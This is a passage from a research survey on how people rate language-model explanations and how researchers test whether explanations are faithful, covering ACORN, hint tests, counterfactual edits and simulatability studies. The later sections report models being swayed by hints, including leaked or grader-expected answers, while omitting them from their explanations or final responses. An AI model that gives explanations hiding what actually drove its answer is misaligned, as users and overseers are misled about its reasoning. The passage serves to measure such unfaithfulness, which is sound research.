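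| Human-written collection | Crowd workers' examples | Researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 45 to 20 | 79 to 7 | 94 to 3 |
| ECQA | 34 to 53 | 46 to 45 | 70 to 20 |
| e-SNLI | 25 to 64 | 41 to 50 | 43 to 50 |

GPT-3 is now very old, so the effect of the setup matters more than which explanations won. The same model lost to ECQA when it imitated explanations written by crowd workers, but tied with ECQA when it imitated ones written by the researchers. CoS-E was also easy to beat. For example, its explanation for a question about what results from applying for a job is "being employed applying for job".

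All three raters preferred GPT-3's explanation of that answer, which reads "Applying for a job can result in being employed" and adds that this is a positive outcome. Two also preferred it to the ECQA explanation, which mentions the interview between applying and being hired. GPT-3's explanation mostly restates the question, so these two raters must have cared about something other than new information. They may have disliked ECQA's second sentence, "Applying for a job may not result in the other options", because they couldn't see any other options.

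### How far raters agree

ACORN selected its raters more carefully. About 700 people took a qualification test, 201 went on to trial rounds, and 28 of those were picked by hand. Each of the 3,500 explanations received ratings from five of the 28. The table shows how well the raters agreed on each of the eight questions and how the majority ratings were distributed.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha | Majority ratings |
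| --- | --- | --- |
| Which answer does it support? | 0.87 | 11% none |
| Contrastive? | 0.78 | 41% yes |
| Related to the question? | 0.66 | 93% yes |
| Overall rating | 0.61 | 16%, 13%, 28%, 28% and 12%, from 1 to 5 stars |
| New information | 0.44 | 30% none, 31% some, 35% sufficient, 2% ample |
| Unnecessary information? | 0.43 | 17% yes |
| Factual? | 0.40 | 84% yes, 4% no, 10% nothing to check |
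| Well-written? | 0.37 | 72% yes |

The high agreement on contrastiveness is partly due to the explanations being rated. In each of ACORN's eight sets, either at least 95% of explanations were contrastive or at most 2% were. Under the guidelines, raters also had to answer "no" if an explanation only supported the correct answer, so they mostly had to notice whether it discussed the alternative. That is much easier than judging whether a reason favours one option over another. For example, an explanation of why a captive monkey would be in a zoo counted as contrastive because it ended with the claim that none of the other options have captive monkeys.

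Low alpha values are harder to interpret when almost every explanation gets the same rating, because the disagreement expected by chance is then very small and a few stray ratings can bring alpha down to zero. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters considered nearly all of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations grammatical, yet alpha for grammar was -0.01. The same effect may explain some of the low agreement on factuality in ACORN, where few explanations were false. It explains less of the low agreement on writing, since more than a quarter of the explanations failed that question.

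Raters can also differ in strictness. Individual ACORN raters' average overall ratings ranged from 2.66 to 3.72 stars, according to Brassard. If a strict rater and a lenient one rank explanations in the same order but always differ by a star, alpha still counts this as disagreement.

Averaging the scores of several raters makes them more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k - 1)r). Treating alpha as r, five raters with an alpha of only 0.37 for writing produce an average with a reliability of about 0.75. ACORN's ratings of writing are therefore good enough to compare large sets of explanations, but one person's rating of one explanation is weak evidence of how well it is written.

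How researchers combine ratings can also change the main result. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters accepted it, and 46% of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations passed. If two out of three had been enough, 78% would have passed.

### Does new information matter?

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had raters judge explanations one at a time. The raters first saw an explanation without the question and judged its grammar and factuality. If they needed more information to judge whether it was true, the explanation counted as lacking "generality". They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added new information, whether that information helped justify the answer, and whether the amount was too little, enough or too much. In a separate run, raters judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

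The table shows the Spearman correlation of each attribute with acceptability, next to the importance that *Acorn* reports for the most similar criterion.

| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability | Importance for ACORN's overall rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar, or good writing | 0.31 | 7% |
| Generality | 0.25 | – |
| Label support | 0.22 | 2% |
| Factuality | 0.17 | 20% |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | – |
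| New information | 0.05 | 58% |
| Unnecessary information | – | 9% |
| Contrastiveness | – | 4% |
| Relevance to the question | – | 0% |

The two columns measure different things, so 58% doesn't correspond to a correlation of 0.58. ACORN's figures come from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the explanations into groups with more similar overall ratings, and each split uses the rating on one criterion. A criterion's importance is normally the share of the total improvement in similarity that comes from splits on that criterion.

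The forest's mean squared error was 0.37, compared with a variance of about 1.6 in the overall ratings. The specific criteria therefore seem to account for most of what ACORN's raters meant by overall quality.

There are at least four reasons why the studies disagree so much about new information.

**The two studies asked different questions.** Wiegreffe and colleagues asked raters to say yes or no to whether an explanation provided anything that wasn't in the question and answer. ACORN's guidelines asked how much information would satisfy the rater, and defined "sufficient" as enough to explain the answer. A false or pointless new fact earns a "yes" on the first question but might not satisfy a rater on the second. ACORN's overall rating is also close to its question about information, because the guidelines reserve five stars for explanations to which the rater "wouldn't add or remove anything".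 An explanation with too little information therefore can't get five stars.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' correlations combine explanations from five sources. The next table shows the average ratings for each source. On most attributes, 1 means every rater said "yes" and -1 means every rater said "no". For amount, -1 means too little information and 1 means too much.

| Source | Acceptable | Grammatical | New information | Amount |
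| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | -0.1 |
| CoS-E | -0.9 | -0.3 | 0.1 | -0.5 |
| ECQA | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | -0.2 |
| e-SNLI | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | -0.1 |

ECQA has by far the most new information but only middling acceptability, perhaps because many of its sentences are ungrammatical. CoS-E scores lowest on both grammar and acceptability. These differences between sources raise the correlation between grammar and acceptability, and hide any benefit of new information within a source.

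ACORN also pools sources, but in a way that favours new information. Its worst explanations often fail on every criterion. For example, one explanation of what a grumpy person is likely to have reads only "A peculiar person", which adds no new information, isn't related to the question and isn't well written. When several ratings fall together, a random forest can attribute most of their effect to one. New information is also rated on a four-step scale, which gives the trees more places to split than a yes-or-no question does.

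Wiegreffe and colleagues correlated individual ratings, while ACORN used majority votes of five people. Individual ratings of new information were very noisy. On GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, agreement was 0.09 for new information and 0.28 for acceptability. With reliabilities that low, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.16 between two people's ratings, because random error multiplies the correlation by √(0.09 × 0.28).

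In ACORN, the same person answered all eight questions about an explanation, one after another, so someone who liked an explanation might have rated it generously on everything. Wiegreffe and colleagues collected acceptability ratings separately, so their correlations often pair one person's opinion of the information with another person's overall verdict. This reduces the effect of a rater's general good impression on the correlations but adds disagreement between raters.

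The best evidence on who is right comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues' own filter. It was trained only on acceptability judgments and always selected among GPT-3's explanations, so differences between sources can't explain its selections. On 156 CommonsenseQA questions, it replaced GPT-3's default explanation with another. The selected explanations averaged 0.7 for new information, compared with 0.1 for the defaults, and acceptability rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

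So people probably do reward new information, at least when it helps justify the answer, and the correlation of 0.05 is misleading. But an explanation that says more has more chances to be wrong, and the filter's choices scored slightly lower than the defaults on factuality (0.7 compared with 0.8). They also scored lower on grammar (0.8 compared with 1.0).

ACORN's other importance figures also need careful interpretation, because a criterion can only matter in this kind of analysis if the explanations differ on it. Label support gets 2%, but few of the explanations argue for a wrong answer, since people wrote most of them to justify the correct one. The low figure therefore doesn't show that raters would forgive an explanation for defending a wrong answer. The explanation about sleeping pills defended one and got one star.

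Much of factuality's 20% could reflect whether an explanation stated any facts at all, rather than whether they were true, if the forest used the same coding as *Acorn*'s table of averages. Explanations with nothing to check were more than twice as common as false ones, and the table scores them lower.

### Better writing helps, but it is hard to say how much

ACORN includes two sets of explanations that GPT-3.5 rewrote to improve their fluency without being given extra information. The originals came from CoS-E and from COPA-SSE, a collection of explanations for two-option questions about causes and effects. Crowd workers wrote the COPA-SSE explanations by typing two phrases and choosing a link such as "causes" from a list, which produced sentences like "Pleasant smell is a way of bring happiness."

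| Set | Explanations | Well-written (0 to 1) | Overall (1 to 5) | Factual (-1 to 1) | Related (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | 500 | 0.34 | 1.89 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| CoS-E, rewritten | 250 | 0.72 | 2.06 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| COPA-SSE | 500 | 0.45 | 2.38 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| COPA-SSE, rewritten | 250 | 0.82 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

For CoS-E, the share of well-written explanations more than doubled, but the overall rating rose by less than a fifth of a star. Good grammar seems to do little for an explanation that lacks useful content. The overall rating rose more for COPA-SSE, where the original explanations had more content.

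The factuality scores rose too, although rewriting a sentence shouldn't make it truer. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises ratings of another. But the averages can't establish that, because they cover different items. Each rewritten set has half as many explanations as the original set. COPA-SSE's 500 originals include the best and the worst explanation for each of 250 questions. If more of the best than the worst were rewritten, the rewritten set would score higher even if rewriting had no effect on ratings.

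Another innocent explanation is that readers can't check a garbled sentence, so making it readable may change its rating from "nothing to check" to "factual". The averages and standard deviations imply that about 15% of the original COPA-SSE explanations were rated as having nothing to check, compared with 9% of the rewritten ones. However, the share rated false also fell, from about 12% to 3%, which readability alone is less likely to explain.

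According to the *Acorn* dataset's web page, each row includes every worker's ratings and the ID of the original explanation, so anyone should be able to match the rewritten explanations to their originals and test properly for a halo effect.

Brassard did compare matched pairs in a later experiment. Automatic edits changed one quality of an explanation at a time, and people rated both versions. Brassard kept only the 540 pairs in which the raters' judgment of the targeted quality changed as intended. The experiment therefore can't show how often people notice such changes, but it can show whether other ratings changed as well. The table gives the average rating for new information, on a scale from 0 to 3, in five of the published examples.

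| Edit | New information before | New information after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite a clumsy explanation of craters | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Reverse the facts in an explanation about candle smoke | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Remove all but the first sentence about a faulty mailbox | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Add irrelevant sentences about coffee | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Remove the contrast from an explanation about a museum | 1.0 | 1.4 |

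Only the mailbox edit was meant to change the amount of information. But raters also lowered their information score when the facts became false, even though the guidelines told them to ignore truth on this question, and when the explanation got longer but less relevant. Brassard reports that the edits consistently affected this rating, and suspects that raters took it to mean the amount of *useful* information.

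This supports the view that ACORN's most important criterion is partly a summary of the others. An explanation has to be true, relevant and understandable before a reader finds its information useful, which helps explain why the rating predicts overall quality so well. The crater example also goes against a simple halo effect, since raters gave the better-written version a lower score for information.

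### Contrast, length and whether raters can see the options

In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues designed ECQA's explanations to refute the wrong options as well as justify the right one. They can therefore be compared with GPT-3.5's explanations of the same kind of question, which almost never mention the wrong options. The average ratings for these two sources appear below, along with those for two sources of contrastive explanations for two-option questions.

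| Source | Options | Contrastive | New information (0 to 3) | Unnecessary information | Well-written | Overall (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 3.20 |
| ECQA | 5 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.21 |
| Crowd workers | 2 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 4.32 |

On five-option questions, explanations without contrast are rated slightly higher overall. The difference of 0.15 stars is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that people dislike contrast. The contrastive explanations, from ECQA, are well written much less often, which could easily account for the difference. On two-option questions, explanations with contrast did very well, but they were also fluent, factual and informative. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of contrast.

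Individual examples show that contrast is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high rating. One five-star explanation says that vehicles travelled slowly because fog stops drivers from seeing far ahead, and doesn't mention the other option, that it was cloudy. An ECQA explanation about where to find rows of seats around a court discusses all four wrong options but got only two stars. One of its claims is that soccer stadiums don't have seats in rows.

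The 4% figure for contrastiveness may also be too low. An explanation that rules out the couch by stating that mosquitoes are rare indoors is contrastive because of a new fact, and the random forest may attribute the whole benefit to new information.

ECQA's explanations also show how much the setup can affect ratings of length. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters gave them an average of 0.5 for amount of information, which means that at least half of the ratings were "too much". Raters rarely chose this option for explanations from other sources. In ACORN, the majority of raters found unnecessary information in only 11% of ECQA's explanations.

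The questions weren't identical, but the more important difference may be that only ACORN's raters could see the other options. One ECQA explanation, for the question of what a cat can do if it can't talk, begins "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." This is confusing unless the reader knows that "see king" was one of the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the options may have made their ratings slightly unfair to ECQA. Researchers who want to measure both contrastiveness and minimality therefore have to show raters the other options.

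Even in ACORN, contrastive explanations were less likely to include unnecessary information when there was only one alternative to rule out. Raters found it in at most 1% of those for two-option questions. This fits the argument that one foil shortens an explanation and several can lengthen it, though the sources differ in other ways too.

Information sufficiency and minimality don't always conflict in practice. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, trained a small system to rewrite explanations by minimising

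β · I(X; T) - I(T; Z)

Here X is the original explanation, T is a compressed representation of it, and Z is the question with its answer. I measures how much information one of these gives about another, and β sets how strongly the system compresses. The left-hand term favours minimality by penalising whatever T keeps from X, while the right-hand term favours sufficiency by rewarding T for keeping what relates to Z.

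The system shortened explanations from OPT-13B, another older model, by about 44% on ECQA's questions. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average rating for conciseness rose from 1.73 to 2.59, and the rating for sufficiency rose slightly, from 2.02 to 2.17. Cutting padding can therefore improve an explanation on both criteria. The two criteria should conflict only when further cuts would remove something the reader needs.

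The same raters gave ECQA's human-written explanations 2.99 out of 3 for grammar and 2.60 for conciseness. These scores are hard to reconcile with the complaints about grammar and length in the other two studies. The raters were comparing ECQA with rambling text from OPT-13B and fragments from another system, which probably raised its scores. Scores for the same collection are comparable across studies only if the studies used the same questions, scale and competing texts.

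### What predicts which answer people prefer

Instead of collecting ratings, developers now often show people two responses and ask which is better. Li and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such preferences with the 12 attributes they had collected from earlier work. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a smaller test set.

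Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B) scored the responses on each attribute, and three of the researchers scored a random sample. A model made of decision trees then predicted people's preferences from these scores. To see which attributes it relied on, Li and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the attributes. Two datasets and four sources of scores gave them eight rankings of the attributes.

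Correctness was among the top five attributes in all eight rankings, completeness in seven, and plausibility in five. Completeness means that the response includes all the necessary steps and evidence. Plausibility ranked highly even though it only means that the response sounds right, regardless of truth. When people compare solutions to a hard problem and can't check them, they may have to go by how the solutions sound.

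Grammar didn't reach the top five in any ranking, although it had the highest correlation in Wiegreffe and colleagues' results. The most likely reason is that chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes, so grammar no longer separates good responses from bad ones. Crowd workers' explanations in CoS-E and ECQA were full of such mistakes.

The results for length are mixed. Conciseness was in the top five in five rankings, but in two of those it made a response less likely to win. Informativeness was in the top five in seven and had a negative effect in two. With GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench, both effects were negative. This is more likely to be because the attributes overlap than because people wanted responses that were neither concise nor informative. Once the model accounts for completeness, the remaining differences in informativeness may mostly reflect details that nobody needs. Eighty questions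 are also very few for separating 12 related attributes.

The two responses being compared can also give different answers, and people naturally prefer the correct one, a problem Wiegreffe and colleagues had tried to avoid. Correctness may therefore seem important mainly because people are judging the answers rather than the explanations. Li and colleagues also studied only mathematics and logic, where a single wrong step can ruin an explanation. Correctness may matter less in everyday questions because most explanations are already true.

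Breaking preferences down can still reveal differences that a single ranking hides. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on arithmetic and self-consistency. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, ranked in the top three overall but repeated itself a lot.

### Why a good rating isn't evidence of faithfulness or usefulness

Wiegreffe and colleagues' study also provides a direct test of whether acceptable explanations are faithful. They asked GPT-3 to answer the questions without showing it the gold labels, and it got only 51% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on the sentence task. For the rest, it had written an explanation of an answer different from its own, so those explanations weren't accounts of why GPT-3 gave its answer.

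Raters found the explanations just as acceptable when GPT-3's own answer was wrong as when it was right. Acceptability averaged 0.5 in both cases on CommonsenseQA, and on the sentence task it was slightly higher when the answer was wrong (0.1 compared with -0.1). Some other ratings did differ. On CommonsenseQA, for example, explanations were less factual and supported the label less well when GPT-3's own answer was wrong. But the acceptability ratings didn't reveal that GPT-3's answer differed from the label it was explaining, as Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against rating faithfulness predicts.

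A filter can predict fairly well which explanations people will accept without using the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a version of their filter on the explanations alone. On CommonsenseQA, it picked an explanation that all three raters accepted for 47% of questions, compared with 31% for random picks and 60% for the version that also used the question and answer. Much of what people reward is therefore visible in the explanation's text alone, such as whether it is grammatical and sounds informative.

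Ratings are also weak evidence that an explanation would help anyone. Under ACORN's guidelines, raters imagine that an AI system offers them the explanation, and judge whether its reasoning convinces them and how much information would satisfy them. But the raters already know, for example, why vehicles slow down in fog. Their satisfaction may not match that of someone who is confused about the subject, such as a child or a person reading about an unfamiliar illness.

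Raters also had less to work out than users do, because Wiegreffe and colleagues told them to assume that the answer was right. Users have to decide whether to believe the answer, and a convincing explanation could lead them to accept a wrong one. The researchers warned about such unwarranted trust and advised against using GPT-3's explanations in real applications. To find out whether an explanation helps or misleads, a study would have to measure how well people do a task with and without it.

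## Tests on models: does the explanation match what the model does?

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, because readers can't rate it and nobody can look up a model's reasons. Most explanations imply how the model would answer a slightly different question. If a model explains that it turned down a loan because the applicant's income was low, a higher income should make approval more likely. A researcher can test this by raising the income and asking again.

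### Change the input and look for the change in the explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into a question until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second describes a tall person in a suit. The model said that the second sentence might or might not be true, because not all men are tall. The test then went as follows:

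1. The researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit."
2. The model's answer changed to "contradiction".
3. Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person."
4. The word "blue" had changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention it, so the explanation failed.

They tested versions of T5, a small language model, on three datasets. At least one insertion exposed an unfaithful explanation for up to 37% of the questions in e-SNLI, 52% in ComVE (which asks which of two sentences defies common sense) and 59% in CoS-E. They tried up to 32 insertions per question, and more attempts would probably have raised these figures, so the figures don't estimate how often the explanations were unfaithful.

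The test can fail a faithful explanation and pass an unfaithful one. An inserted word may change the answer by drawing the model's attention to another part of the sentence. An explanation that correctly mentions that part but not the inserted word would fail. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to be rare. An explanation that repeats the whole question, on the other hand, will always contain the inserted word and pass. The test therefore favours long explanations, which conflicts with minimality.

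*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses this design. A GPT model wrote 20 different insertions for each question, each an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb.

Atanasova and colleagues also turned explanations into new questions to check whether the model would give the same answer. This tests a kind of information sufficiency, but for the model instead of a reader. In one T5 example, the explanation was that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. But when the researchers gave the model "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair of sentences, it answered that the second follows from the first, a different answer from its original one. Of the explanations the researchers could convert, about 17% to 24% failed in e-SNLI and 23% to 40% in ComVE. However, they could convert fewer than half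 of the e-SNLI explanations, because the method relies on set phrases such as "X is the same as Y".

### Add a hint and see whether the explanation acknowledges it

A hint gives the researcher more control than a random word because it pushes the model towards a particular answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design for chain-of-thought explanations in 2023 and found that hints swayed models' answers without appearing in the explanations.

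*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a simple arithmetic example. A model has to say whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6. It multiplies the numbers and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. Its explanation gives a false calculation and doesn't mention the user's suggestion.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final response. The models answered 498 multiple-choice exam and science questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. If a model switched to that option, Young counted its answer as influenced. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

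The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the influenced answers. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size accounted for little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56% and 81%.

Young also scored the same answers in a second way. A program searched each chain of thought for keywords such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Where there was no match, three other language models voted on whether the chain of thought contained an acknowledgement.

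| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude (%) | Acknowledged, according to word search and vote (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Somebody obtained the answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
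| All | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate in the word search and the second-lowest in Claude's judgments. This is probably because many explanations mention the professor but then argue for the answer as if the model had reached it independently. The word search counts any mention, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Claude's test is closer to what faithfulness requires, but Claude could judge only from the text.

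Rates also vary between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's study but 39% in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the 75% rate is higher because that study's hints were more explicit, its judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

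Models mentioned the hint much more often in their chains of thought than in their final responses, so a user who sees only the final response usually doesn't find out about it. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged in their reasoning. But the final responses may simply have been short because the instructions only asked for an answer.

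*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes an attempt to separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. Three small models each wrote 128 explanations per question, and the researchers estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance was almost 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. For two Llama models, it stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker.

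The 90% figure is consistent with most explanations leaving out the hint. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, about 89% of groups of 16 would contain at least one that did. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally sees only one explanation, which would usually omit it.

The paper's other evidence is stronger. When the researchers put "..." in place of explanations that omitted the hint, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and 60% in one. So at least some of these explanations had affected the answer, even though they left out an important cause.

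### Ask for an edit that would change the answer, and try it

A researcher can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. Suppose a model classifies the review "A slow film with a superb cast" as positive. The researcher asks it to make the review negative with as few changes as possible, and it writes "A slow film with a weak cast." The researcher then asks the model to classify the new review. If it answers "negative", the edit has worked.

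Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models this way on film reviews and e-SNLI. They measured three properties separately:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of edits that change the model's answer.
- **Minimality** is how much of the original text survives. They calculate it as 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text, and also compare the meanings of the two texts.
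- **Human alignment** is the share of edits that fall on words people had marked as evidence for the answer. If a model makes four edits and three fall on marked words, it scores 75%.

Minimality matters because a model could make nearly any review negative by replacing it with "This film is terrible." Human alignment measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a model may rely on words that people consider irrelevant.

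Larger models did much better on faithfulness. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Size also correlated strongly with human alignment (0.78) but more weakly with the amount of text preserved (0.32).

When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked. But the edits also changed the answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked better.

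A successful edit is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because any competent writer can make a positive review negative without knowing how a particular model classifies it. The test would be more informative if researchers compared different models' edits of the same review.

### Ask an observer to predict other answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a test based on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behavior from its explanations. The observer reads one answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to related questions. An explanation is precise if the predictions are right, and general if it allows predictions about a wide variety of questions.

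High precision isn't enough, because an observer might have predicted just as well without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much it adds:

gain = predictor accuracy with the explanation − predictor accuracy without it

They also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%.

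For example, a model might classify a patient as having heart disease. The predictor, another language model, receives the patient's details and the classification, then predicts how the model will classify a similar patient of a different age. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If age affects the model's classifications, a faithful explanation should help the predictor account for it.

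Mayne and colleagues created 7,000 pairs of questions from datasets about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They used real records because random insertions can produce odd sentences. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. With less similar cases, predicting the model's second answer could depend on information that its first explanation doesn't cover. For example, if a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, predicting how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill mostly requires knowing its estimate of the bill's weight.

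Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The gains were between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. They varied by subject, from 6% of the largest possible gain on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Some explanations were misleading. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% were followed by a wrong prediction from all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted the clear and reasonable-sounding principle it had given.

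Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows what percentage of the possible gain each kind of explanation achieved.

| Family explained | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
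| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations were always slightly better than other models' explanations, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models achieved about nine-tenths of the benefit without any access to the model they were explaining. Most of the gain must come from something the models share, such as a sensible account of which symptoms matter. Only the small remainder is evidence that an explanation contains information about the model that wrote it.

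In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people as well as language models. The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The follow-up questions came from seven methods. One replaced a key term, turning "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car.

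| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56 | 54 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58 | 58 |
| Reverse an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Replace a key term | 76 | 80 |
| Change a word such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 |
| Add supporting facts | 76 | 82 |

The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be no more than chance.

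Language models gained far more as predictors. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain may come from the models guessing more often, since they could also label the answer impossible to infer. Questions made by replacing a key term often produced the largest gains for the weaker model, while those made by changing words such as "all" worked well for the stronger one.

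The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about Mayne and colleagues' results, because all their predictors were language models. Their gains show that explanations contain usable information, but not that people would use it.

The advantage of chain of thought also seems to depend on the setup. In this study, explanations written after the answer helped language models at least as much as chain of thought did. In Hong and Roth's other 2026 study, which used questions about a passage, chain of thought did much better.

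All these tests use questions with a few possible answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), observers instead infer what a longer text might contain, and the researchers check whether the model's text contains it. Mayne and colleagues still consider measuring gains on free-form text an open problem.

### Consistent behaviour or the process behind it?

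Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests like these measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. A model might use one set of parameters to choose an answer and another to explain it. Its answers and explanations could then agree on every test question even if the explanations had nothing to do with how the model chose.

Their results for GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, show that a pass can be misleading. Its explanations passed the hint test 99% to 100% of the time on three tasks. But GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers changed the input, so it had almost no chance to leave out the reason for a change. A good test should count only influenced answers, as Young did.

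Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that gets somewhat closer to the model's process. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The score is 1 if the patterns match and -1 if they are opposite. If "blue" strongly affects the answer but not the explanation, the score falls. But a model could use the same words for one reason in the answer and another in the explanation, and Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure also captures only self-consistency.

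Mayne and colleagues instead argue that if an explanation is faithful, people who have read it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions, and that this is the main way users benefit from explanations. For example, someone who has been refused a loan wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision. If the explanation lets them correctly predict that it would, they have little reason to care about the model's parameters.

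This is a good defence of the test's usefulness, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The explanation "I added the units and carried the one" is false of the program that looks up two-digit sums in a table, but it would still help an observer predict the program's answers. It would mislead the observer only on three-digit numbers, which aren't in the table. Predictive tests therefore support conclusions about questions similar to the ones tested. They are weaker evidence about unusual questions, where knowing the real process would be most valuable.

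The same limit applies when a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive of this kind, and they say it is unknown how their result relates to more adversarial situations. It would be clearer to report their result as predictive value and leave open how much of it comes from faithfulness.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and their own measure on the same 11 models. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% on the hint test to 65% on the word-insertion test. Some disagreement is reasonable because the word-insertion test used explanations written after the answer, while the hint test used chain of thought.

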